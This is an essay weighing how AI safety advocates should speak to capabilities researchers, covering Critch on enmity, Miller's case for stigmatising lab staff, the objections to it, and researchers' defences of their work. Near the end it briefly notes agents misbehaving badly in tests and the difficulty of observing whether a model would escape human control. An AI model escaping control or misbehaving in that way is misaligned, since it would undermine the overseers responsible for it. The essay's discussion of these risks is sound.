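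Ngo described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, the best young machine-learning researchers gather there because they enjoy discussing models. They absorb the main ideas about alignment as background knowledge, and when the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to write it. In the other, the community becomes something like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most competent people in the field. It obstructs useful safety research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, and the regulation it wins has many gaps.

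He admitted he was caricaturing both, but two details of the bad future had already happened. Some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it would contribute to the problem, and someone in an AI safety space had called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

Another participant replied that one could just as easily reverse the two stories. The friendly community of researchers might make progress too slowly, or draw more talent into capabilities work. The activist movement might build broad coalitions and win national legislation, as environmentalists have done while also securing hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo accepted that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy, but he thought alignment research would be harder to speed up that way, because money is less of a bottleneck and progress is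 harder to measure. He also said he would like AI development to go more slowly, and that he wasn't asking people to stop advocating a pause, only to think about the culture they were creating.

Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024. In his resignation message, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He said there was "no single main driver", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*. His departure makes it a little harder to dismiss his warning as loyalty to an employer, but it doesn't show how many researchers insults drive away. Ngo's only evidence on that is the story about his friend. One story is enough reason not to compare a colleague to Hitler, but it is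 poor evidence against calmly telling a colleague that their work is dangerous.

### Promoting enmity

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), Andrew Critch worries less about recruitment than about open conflict. Critch is a mathematician who heads the company Encultured AI and works part-time at the University of California, Berkeley, on AI that is compatible with human interests. He proposes that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and that conflict leads to catastrophe.

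By enmity, he means something worse than conflict. Two parties in a conflict can be looking hard for a solution that suits both, whereas enemies generally don't look for one. If each group believes that it must destroy the other to get what it wants, each is more likely to try. Someone who tells a group that it has an enemy can therefore help to create one, even if the speaker is honest. Critch grades five ways in which a person called Alice might talk about two groups on bad terms:

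| Critch's grade | What Alice does |
| --- | --- |
| Not promoting enmity | A member of a third group asks her privately whether the two leaders hate each other. She says "I'm not sure", or that the leaders should answer that themselves. |
| Minimal | She tells one colleague, who has no connection to either group, that she thinks the leaders basically hate each other. |
| Weak | She tells a few colleagues who do have connections to the groups. |
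| Moderate | At a meeting with both groups, she says that they obviously want to destroy each other if they can. |
| Strong | In a high-profile post, she tells one leader that the other hates them and wants to destroy them. |

Telling a researcher "I think your research makes a catastrophe more likely" doesn't fall on this scale, because it involves no claim of hatred. Telling a meeting that the people at a particular lab don't care whether your children live would be near the top. The scale therefore limits how safety researchers should talk about capabilities researchers, but leaves them fairly free when talking to those researchers directly.

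Critch's public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts they would. He was struck that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether it was wise to stir up hostility between military leaders and AI developers.

Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) gives an example of harm to relations with AI researchers. Critch used to find the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful and reasonable. He wrote that between roughly 2015 and 2020, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. He thought LeCun's public opinions on AI risk then became much worse, and he partly blamed the people who had been rude. This is one observer's account. LeCun also had technical reasons for doubting the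 danger, so the rudeness may have changed his tone more than his opinions.

In the 2023 post, Critch asked readers to be nice to people they disagree with, even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20% and wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models. In the same sentence as that request, he said that the risk is real and people need to talk about it.

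### When one side is already fighting

Several commenters objected that enmity can be one-sided. If one group already treats another as an enemy and the second group doesn't notice, the second may be worse off than if it fought back. Someone who "promotes enmity" may just be warning the victims. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but said Yudkowsky was doing something else, because he had been attacking both Hegseth and the head of Anthropic.

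Another commenter went further, arguing that if a group is endangering everyone by honest mistake, and the people in danger would act sooner if they were angry, then anger could be worth promoting even if it became mutual. The reply was that mutual hostility would make it harder to show the group its mistake, and that the group might become a real enemy and win. This exchange applies closely to AI researchers, since most of them presumably mean no harm, and anger would probably waste a safety researcher's opportunity to talk to one over lunch.

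Mike Levine objects to blaming AI safety advocates for their conflict with industry. He argues that this assumes unregulated companies are the normal state of affairs and that any attempt at oversight starts the conflict. He is right that a request for caution isn't an attack, but companies may still react as if it were, and anyone phrasing the request has to allow for that.

Some of the disagreement is about what an enemy is. In *How to think about enemies*, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, uses the word for any group whose interests have a lasting conflict with one's own and should be expected to work against them. His example is Greenpeace, as seen by supporters of nuclear power. An enemy in this sense needn't be evil, and there is usually plenty of room to negotiate. Alfour thinks that nice people who refuse to see enemies keep losing to them. Alexander saw an alliance worth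 protecting, but Alfour thinks the community kept supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while feeling bad about it, and that a clear sense of enmity would have helped. Alfour and Critch could both approve of a firm, courteous conversation with a capabilities researcher, but they would disagree about whether to recommend a job on the laboratory's safety team afterwards.

The objection about honesty is harder for Critch to meet. One commenter thought it obvious that relations between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, go beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend summits and write plans assuming the two can cooperate like normal business leaders. If people who know better soften what they say to avoid promoting enmity, those plans will fail. The commenter added that many people hold truth-seeking sacred and lose trust in anyone who compromises it even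 slightly for a good cause.

On Critch's scale, Alice scores best if she says "I'm not sure", but that is a lie if she is sure. Her other answer, that the leaders should speak for themselves, is honest and serves the same purpose. Critch mostly wants people to think about how much, how often and where they mention enmity, which they can do without saying anything false. This restraint leaves some listeners less well informed, and he grants that the benefits of open discussion may sometimes outweigh the harm.

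The sharpest exchange under the post was about whether to care what AI researchers think at all. A commenter wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that trying to talk them out of it one by one is nearly pointless because others will replace them for the money. Someone replied that researchers are currently justified in being unsure whether their work will kill people, so confident accusations won't persuade them and may lead them to see themselves as villains. This person thought it better to tell researchers that they are doing a bad thing than that they are bad people. Another commenter offered to talk to anyone doing or seriously considering capabilities research and explain kindly and openly why they shouldn't, but admitted having no real track record of doing so.

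## The case for moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks that people worried about AI have been polite for too long. Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked people to name the danger plainly, and in a mid-2025 comment under it, Miller argued that they should name the culprits too. He wrote that the people who lead, staff, fund, lobby for or defend the companies trying to build superintelligence are doing evil, and that everyone else should call them evil, shun them and punish them.

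Soares's 2023 request exempted alignment researchers who advance capabilities by accident, but Miller condemns almost everyone involved, including safety staff at these companies, whose work he regards as public relations. He thinks researchers should eventually get a chance to redeem themselves by exposing what their employers do and joining the fight against superintelligence, after months of shame, despair and ostracism, all worse than anything they have known.

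### Blame as a sign of sincerity

Miller starts from moral psychology. He says that people morally judge persons, not only acts or impersonal forces such as competition. Safety advocates often describe the AI race as a trap that nobody chose, which leaves ordinary listeners with nobody to be angry at.

Miller then argues that withholding blame makes the warning hard to believe. A parent who thinks somebody is endangering their children denounces that person and gets the neighbours to help. If people say an industry may kill everyone's children but won't condemn anyone who works in it, the public will conclude they don't mean it. Miller suspects the people giving the warning hold back because AI researchers are their friends, housemates and old classmates.

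He has a point, and Scott Alexander's readers had noticed the same oddity. But someone who gives up a well-paid job over the danger, as Coxon did, also shows a sincerity that is hard to dismiss. Miller's argument gives people a reason to call a colleague evil whether or not the colleague is, since the aim is to be believed. To follow it, a speaker who thinks the colleague is honestly mistaken would have to lie.

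Miller argues that courtesy has been tried and has not worked. For a decade, safety experts talked openly with AI developers, and well-meaning effective altruists took jobs inside the companies to nudge them in a safer direction. Meanwhile, capabilities pulled further ahead of safety, and salaries kept rising. The fate of OpenAI's safety teams supports his view. But most of these efforts were cooperative. Hardly anyone asked individual researchers to stop, and in 2023 effective altruists were still arguing about whether it was acceptable to criticise a friend's job. The decade is therefore evidence against relying on goodwill, but much weaker evidence about whether speaking plainly, without insults, would work.

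Miller's last argument is that stigma has worked before. He credits it with a central part in ending slavery, in the women's and gay rights movements, and in the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. Laws depend on police and soldiers who are willing to use force, and he thinks they won't use it against AI developers unless they already believe the law is righteous.

Miller had described how stigma might slow AI two years earlier, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 May 2023, as an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest about how soon AGI would arrive. The essay is a forecast and takes no position on whether a backlash would be good. Miller argued that public disgust could cut off the money and talent that most forecasters assume will keep flowing while they focus on how hard the technical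 problems are. He suggested that mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or a spectacular crime might provoke that disgust.

If parents, spouses and landlords shunned AI researchers, many researchers would leave for video games or cybersecurity. Miller thought they were especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to being admired. The disgust would also spread to anyone who dealt with the laboratories, so investors, cloud providers, banks and even caterers would drop them to protect themselves. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws, and people would report friends and relatives who broke them.

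The essay rejects violence, mainly because violent activists lose the moral high ground. In the comments, Miller said the backlash would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not enough to get researchers hurt. A sympathetic reader doubted that anyone could calibrate the stigma or should try to, and threats against laboratory staff have since strengthened that doubt.

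### Evil work and evil people

The commenter TsviBT agreed with Miller that the conflict was moral as well as technical, but thought he had got something important wrong, because not everyone who does evil is evil. TsviBT cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife Berurya points out that the psalm he relies on asks for an end to sins, not sinners. On this view, one may tell a rising star at a laboratory "The work you're doing is evil", but not "You're evil". Calling the person evil makes it harder for them to change gradually, because their beliefs, friendships and life story all have to change together.

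In practice, it is easy to slip from criticizing the work to criticizing the person. One of the sentences TsviBT approved of tells people who ignore expert warnings that they are being "a disgusting creep", which few listeners would take as a comment on their work.

Miller accepted that he was polarising people and said the time to do it was now, while critics still had some leverage. He also rejected the idea that otherwise good people were caught up in a collective wrong. He argued that the evil was individual, because the companies pay their staff so much that the staff ignore their own qualms.

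Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, judged the conduct nearly as harshly as Miller did. He believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history and were morally responsible for it. He thought it would probably be reasonable for a body like the United Nations to prosecute and imprison nearly all of them. Miller replied that he and Pace were saying the same thing, but that Pace was using gentler words.

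Pace disagreed, saying that most people in prison aren't evil. He reserves "evil" for someone with a settled character who would do great harm in almost any setting, like a competent sociopath who has thought about it and carries on. In his view, a person who makes a horrendous decision under unusual pressure that they wouldn't have made elsewhere has committed an atrocity but doesn't have an evil character. Pace was also afraid of being wrong, because someone who mistakenly marks another person as deeply untrustworthy can't just say "oops" afterwards and owes them something significant.

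This distinction affects whether a conversation is worth having, since, as Kaufman pointed out, there is little point in warning someone who means harm. Someone accused of taking part in an atrocity can also dispute the danger, offer an excuse or leave the job, while someone called evil can do little except deny it. So Pace's charge, though brutal, leaves more room for recognition respect than Miller's.

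The criminologist John Braithwaite made a similar distinction in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He argued that shame reduces crime when a community condemns the act but still treats the offender as a member, and then takes them back. Branding the offender as a bad person tends to increase crime, because outcasts find company among people who admire what they did. AI researchers already work with people who admire what they do. Miller's plan includes welcoming researchers back, but only after months of branding them as bad people.

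*Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments* (Sherman, Strang and Woods, 2000) compared offenders who attended meetings based on Braithwaite's theory with offenders who went to court. Young violent offenders reoffended much less after a meeting, but drink-drivers reoffended slightly more. These results give the theory mixed support, and they come from people who had broken a law. AI researchers haven't, and many of them don't think they have done anything wrong.

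Drake, the Anthropic capabilities researcher, argued in the thread that working at an AI laboratory takes less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even if it can do far more damage, because the staff don't believe they are doing harm. Miller called this special pleading from an insider. He wrote that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion, and that tobacco workers only seem worse because society has stigmatised them for decades. He added that AI researchers have mostly heard the arguments, and that their chief executives have acknowledged the danger.

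Pace added that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still has to help clean up the mess. Drake then conceded that one could reasonably accuse laboratory staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, which can be a serious failing.

Negligence seems a better charge than evil, because a critic can check it by asking how the colleague reached their view of the danger.

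### Who loses a moral contest

A commenter called Knight thought stigma works only when most people already agree. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval seems to deter people from eating meat. Where few people are vegetarian, a militant who calls meat-eaters murderers forces everyone watching to decide which side is bad or stupid, and they mostly decide against the militant. Knight called this a "moral-duel". Both sides lose some standing in it, which is too damaging for a small movement that still needs credibility. Knight's advice was to target the chief executives, if anyone, and leave ordinary researchers alone.

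Miller granted that a tiny minority can hurt itself this way, but denied that the worried are a minority. He said polls show that most people already have serious concerns about AI, but that they lack common knowledge of this. In his view, each worried person needs to know that the others are worried too. Knight recalled a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. Knight was "extremely confused" about how the cause's supporters could be both a tiny minority and a majority.

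People can worry about a technology without condemning those who build it. Sam Altman signed a statement almost identical to the one in that survey and went on running OpenAI, so the public's agreement with it hardly shows that people are ready to ostracise AI researchers. To support Miller, pollsters would have to ask people whether they think it is wrong to work at these companies, and whether they would treat a neighbour differently for doing so.

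Another participant objected to the comparison with meat. Nearly everyone pays for meat, so calling it murder accuses nearly everyone, whereas only a few people build frontier AI. Knight accepted this. But in the essay, Miller expects disgust to spread to anyone who does business with the laboratories, and that now includes many people who pay for a chatbot.

Knight's remaining worry was that the experts whose warnings about AI people trust are often the same people Miller wants to denounce, whereas the public learned about tobacco from doctors and about global warming from climate scientists. Miller cites the laboratory heads' statements about extinction as proof that the danger is real. It is awkward to rely on their judgement while calling them traitors to the species, although they could be right about the danger and still be wicked for creating it.

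Miller has since looked for allies on the American right. At a National Conservatism conference in September 2025, he attacked AI developers as traitors to their species, their nation and their faith, and later berated Palantir's chief technology officer from the audience. When he posted the talk on LessWrong, a reader called Kaj liked the idea of appealing to conservatives' own values, but objected to Miller's accusation that the big AI companies want users to have their closest relationships with AIs. Kaj thought this was false of most of them, though he later conceded that it was partly true of two. People who denounce an industry are tempted to make this sort of mistake, because it is easy to blame every company for the worst conduct of one.

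### How Boaz Barak took it

In the discussion of evil, one commenter gave the example of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and was evil despite apparently being a good husband and father. Another commenter, Said, quoted a description of careerism without moral reflection and hinted that it reminded him of something.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, then joined the discussion as one of the people the tactic was supposed to deter. He doubted it would work and compared it with PETA's animal-rights campaigns, which he didn't think were very effective either. The Holocaust had wiped out much of his extended family, and he found the Nazi comparisons abhorrent. He didn't look forward to dealing with people who made them, whether or not they boycotted him, and an earlier version of his comment had called being ostracised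 by them a bonus.

Habryka answered that he had often appreciated Barak's contributions. But if his own beliefs about the risk were even remotely correct, he wrote, it was hard not to conclude that people at the laboratories were committing the greatest atrocity in history. He said Barak didn't have to agree but could surely see how a sane person might reach that view. Habryka added that he respected some people at these companies, all of whom treated their work as a momentous responsibility in which a mistake could do historic harm. He wished Barak had done the same in this exchange.

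Barak edited his comment to remove the sarcasm. He explained that he worked on alignment because he took the risk very seriously, that he liked talking to people who disagreed with him, and that he had preordered Soares's book. But he would not accept Nazi comparisons, and he thought that radicals often set back their own causes. Miller replied that risking extinction for the promise of utopia was the radical position.

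Pace hadn't noticed Said's hint until he wondered why Barak was so upset. He told Said that an open comparison would have been better than a sly one, because people can answer an open attack. Said, who is Jewish himself, stood by the comparison and thought it irresponsible to refuse to learn from that history. Barak thanked Pace and said he was happy to have a constructive debate.

Barak's word isn't enough to show that stigma doesn't work, since few people would admit that shaming might change their behaviour, and an unpleasant thread is much milder than the ostracism Miller has in mind. Still, his reactions are informative. Habryka's charge was as grave as anyone's, but he made it with some respect, and Barak toned down his own comment and explained himself. The Eichmann comparison mainly made Barak want to avoid the people who made it. Ostracism only hurts people who want the company of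 those ostracizing them, and insults quickly make them stop wanting it.

### Whom the weapons bans stigmatised

Most of Miller's historical examples involve stigma against practices and things. The anti-slavery movement, in his words, stigmatised slavery, and the campaign against landmines stigmatised landmines. He wants to stigmatise people, including junior staff, so the weapons bans support his case only if the people who developed the weapons were also stigmatised.

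Stigma against landmines mostly came before strong law and helped to produce it. Governments had agreed on weak restrictions in 1980, and six organisations launched an international campaign for a ban in 1992. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price describes how activists publicised the harm to civilians, linked mines to weapons that people already found abhorrent, and made governments justify keeping mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed a ban. This is what Miller would expect, but the stigma mainly targeted the weapon and the states that used it.

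Some of the pressure did reach manufacturers. Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped to make mines or their parts in *Exposing the Source* (1997), and 17 of them, including Motorola, promised to stay out of the business. This resembles the pressure on suppliers that Miller's essay predicts. But the campaigners wanted companies to change their policies and didn't ask anyone to shun the engineers.

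The stigma also had limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. If fear of a rival can undo a stigma this well established, a stigma against AI research would be hard to sustain wherever governments believe they are in a race.

The first law against biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned their use in war before any country had a large arsenal, but several countries developed them anyway. Jeanne Guillemin's history *Biological Weapons* (2005) describes the worst case, that of Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor whose unit killed prisoners in experiments. After the war, American officials protected him from prosecution in exchange for his data.

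President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker attributes this partly to doubts about the weapons' military value and partly to public anger over chemical weapons, including an accident in Utah that killed thousands of sheep. The anger was aimed at the government. A 1972 treaty then banned biological weapons and called their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes how the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Because the work was secret, outsiders could not shun the scientists for doing it.

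So stigma can help get a technology banned, but neither case shows that ostracising researchers helps. Knight made a similar point in the thread, saying that campaigns against weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies and politicians, which leaves attacks on researchers "sort of untested". Ostracism might work better on AI researchers than it would have on weapons scientists at closed sites, because AI researchers live among their critics and can easily find other jobs.

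Miller knows of one case where stigma fell directly on researchers, some of them in his own field. He writes that hostile activists held back evolutionary psychology, behaviour genetics and intelligence research by scaring off students, cutting off funding and keeping work out of leading journals. He thinks those fields deserved better, and he suggests using the same methods against AI for a better cause. If his account is right, the methods can work, but they worked against people he considers innocent. In his 2023 essay, he adds that the researchers who stayed in those fields were the disagreeable, thick-skinned ones. If the same thing happened at a frontier laboratory, the people most troubled by the charge would leave first, and the colleagues who care least about others' opinions of them would build the next model.

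## The reply that the work is not harmful

Many capabilities researchers disagree that their work is harmful, however politely someone tells them so. Some expect faster AI to save lives. Others think that the work would go on without them, that careful people should be the ones doing it, that safety research needs strong models, or that the danger is small. These answers can conflict. For example, a researcher can't claim to save lives by speeding up AI while also saying that it would arrive just as soon without them.

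### Faster AI would save lives

In early 2025, a student asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, why people weren't "publicly shaming AI researchers every day". Matthew Barnett appears to have written one of the replies, since another participant credits him with its argument. Soon afterwards, Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

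Barnett replied that it matters to develop AI quickly as well as safely. If AI speeds up medicine, it could spare many of his relatives from illness or death, and most people have relatives in the same position. He therefore thinks well of companies like Anthropic, which push AI forward while working on safety. He added that the argument depends on believing that catastrophe is unlikely, or doubting that delay would make it much less likely.

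The student answered that if AI goes well, people will enjoy utopia for a million years, so an extra 1% risk of losing it takes away 10,000 years in expectation, far more than the couple of years gained by starting sooner. Barnett replied that he gives a lot of weight to people who are alive now, as most economic and political analysis does, and that nobody has much insight into which actions will improve the world millions of years from now.

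*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops the argument about people now alive in much more detail. The source is surprising because the philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the idea that AI could end humanity. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

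In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how good the medicine is. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%.

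This model compares launching now with never launching, but even Soares asks people to stop only for a time. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. For many settings, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

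That is about the best defence a capabilities researcher could have, since they do the part that Bostrom wants done fast. But it depends on the companies pausing at the end. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't imply any policy on its own. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he added that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse its exclusive focus on existing people except as one part of a more complicated view.

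The best objection is about consent, and in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention it. If you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he expects that most wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think you were crazy for asking. Many of them also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

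The comparison with surgery helps Häggström, because a surgeon asks the patient first. The student had raised a similar objection with Barnett, asking who gave the laboratories the right to risk 8 billion lives. Barnett answered that he doubts there is an objective morality and sees little difference between causing harm and allowing it. But one can accept both points and still think people should have a say in a gamble with their lives. A better reply would be that the sick haven't consented to waiting either. That has some force, although most people think it is worse to risk someone's life than to fail to save it.

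### Someone else would do the work

So many people apply to AI companies that turning down a job there may mostly change who does it. An anonymous adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) estimated that one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field's effort, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021. A safety-minded person could meanwhile gain skills and standing that would help safety much more later. The adviser didn't extend this argument to big actors such as laboratories.

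80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, doesn't find replaceability very convincing. A job offer is a reason to think the person would do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another good researcher probably adds to the work instead of just displacing someone. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it otherwise. It is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't say the argument is never right.

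The adviser's fraction also says less than it seems to, since 1/6,000 of an enormous harm can still be a large harm.

Companies and countries say the same thing about their rivals. As in Grace's toy game, this is a good reason to race only if the rival will race too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, agrees in an essay on slowing AI down. Carlsmith adds that two sides can end up racing because each assumes the other will, and concedes that some competitors don't believe in the danger and would rush whatever anyone else did.

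This matters less for one engineer, because rival companies won't slow down if she resigns. She can still be wrong about her replacement, who may be slower than she is, or there may not be one.

### Careful people should be at the frontier

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run AI Safety Camp, a programme for new safety researchers, thinks that even safety researchers do harm by working at these companies. A commenter on his post, Ellen (2024), *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, replied that the companies may well build superintelligence with or without people who worry about safety, so it is better to have such people involved. Beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, and a few persuasive people can shift them.

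The commenter also defended capabilities jobs, and suggested that they might matter even more than safety jobs. Engineers may see more of what a company is developing than its safety staff do, so they have more chances to raise the alarm. An engineer who worries about extinction is also harder to dismiss than a safety researcher, whose job is to worry about it.

There is some evidence that insiders can change what their companies do. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells frontier staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and reports that OpenAI's employees got clarifications and commitments from the company after raising concerns about its political activities. Careful companies may also influence others. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours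 thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

But the company can change the employee, too. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may lead people to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay can keep them in a job after they have decided to leave. It advises them to keep friends outside work, and says the hope of influencing the company's culture shouldn't be a big reason for joining. Ellen adds that managers can reassign safety researchers to other work, and that the company can use their presence to look responsible. He would prefer the laboratories to hire less talented people.

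He also asked why, if insiders were going to sound the alarm, nobody had done so. The commenter answered that there was nothing to reveal yet, since everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI, and that whistleblowers would matter once a company had AGI internally. Ellen didn't want to wait that long, because by then the companies would have entrenched their power and there would be almost no margin for error.

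The main weakness of the inside-influence argument is that a researcher who plans to speak up when it matters looks, from the outside, just like one who will never speak up, and the researcher may not know which they are. Someone who relies on this defence should at least be able to say what would make them protest or leave.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Another participant in *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* suggested that Anthropic's staff see tests on real frontier models as crucial to a science of safety. The participant came to a similar view after doing more technical work, and grew sceptical of safety research done without actual models.

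According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies offer safety researchers stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has followed AI development from universities into companies. A safety researcher who leaves a company may therefore lose the best material to work on.

However, safety researchers may need access to the strongest models, but that doesn't mean they need anyone to build stronger ones sooner. Several companies already have frontier models, and there is plenty left to learn about them. A defender could answer that a company's safety team will do the most useful work if the company stays near the frontier, which requires employing capabilities researchers too. That is reasonable if the company would use its position for safety, so it supports the colleague on the pretraining team only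 as far as that colleague can trust the company's leaders.

Ellen disputes the argument for a different reason. He thinks safety researchers can't keep up with models as engineers make them more complex, and that methods for inspecting and steering models also help companies turn them into products. If he is right, even the safety team is adding to the problem. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, even when it also speeds up AI development, but acknowledges strong disagreement about which research does.

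### Catastrophe is unlikely

The simplest reply is that the danger is small, and about a quarter of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put it at around 1% or less. Some people reach this view by using the systems. The participant who wanted safety researchers to study real models found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly capable and well behaved, and didn't think it increased the risk of extinction. They had come to expect that making AI safe would be like making steam engines safe, a problem engineers could solve through practice. In 2024, Barnett listed in *Matthew Barnett's Quick takes* several unusual views that make him more hopeful about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

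Häggström quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a neat theory of AI behaviour turns out to be wrong. Amodei takes the danger seriously but objects to predictions of certain doom. Häggström replies that nobody denied there were complications, and that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes the theory likely to fail in humanity's favour, he should explain what it is.

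Experience with today's models is also weak evidence about systems that could overpower us. When a model can't escape human control, we have few chances to see what it would do if it could. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can misbehave badly in tests, but not that they will end humanity.

A low estimate of the risk doesn't make the work harmless. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a researcher who believes the risk is 1% still needs to explain why the benefits justify it.

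### Which jobs 80,000 Hours defends

People who work at the laboratories sometimes point out that 80,000 Hours advertises jobs there. The organisation's position has become less favourable. In 2023, an earlier version of its review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the review, told Ellen that a laboratory job could be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety. But introducing the new version, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that the past year's events had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

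In its current review, 80,000 Hours says "it's complicated". It defends jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including safety research, some governance work, and protecting models from theft. It believes that the overwhelming majority of other jobs speed AI up, whether by training better models or by helping the company with marketing, sales or human resources. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust a company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good. Its rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is that people shouldn't do work if one of the main effects is to speed up the most powerful AI.

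So a capabilities researcher can't cite 80,000 Hours in their defence without also making a case for their company.

In the review, 80,000 Hours also ranks capabilities work. It thinks that people who scale up models contribute most to the acceleration, while those who fine-tune finished models or build applications contribute less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model. The ranking is from August 2024 and has become outdated. A month later, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improved reasoning to reinforcement learning after pretraining. A colleague who works on post-training may therefore be doing frontier capabilities research today.

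People disagree about individual vacancies too. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours listed jobs for prompt engineers, IT support staff and product engineers as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, although they seemed to help the companies grow. The organisation removed a software engineering job he had flagged, on a team handling human data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. An objector should therefore ask what someone is currently working on.

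One critic of the job board, commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, was more concerned about where people would otherwise have been than about what they do inside the companies. The critic thought the listings gave the most ethically motivated people a "green light" to join them, when they might have accepted academic salaries and become independent critics or government advisers. That could be a real loss even if their work at the companies is harmless.

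### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith agrees with the objectors about almost everything except what he should do. He worked at Open Philanthropy for about seven years and came to lead a team that investigated AI risks. In November 2025, he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. His job isn't capabilities research, but he discusses whether the company as a whole does harm.

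He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause that. He believes everyone who works there should face this directly. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and a wiser world wouldn't let any company try yet. He thinks better medicine and faster growth don't justify the danger, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build superintelligence anyway.

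Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thinks it is unusually likely to do so. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. In a footnote, he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

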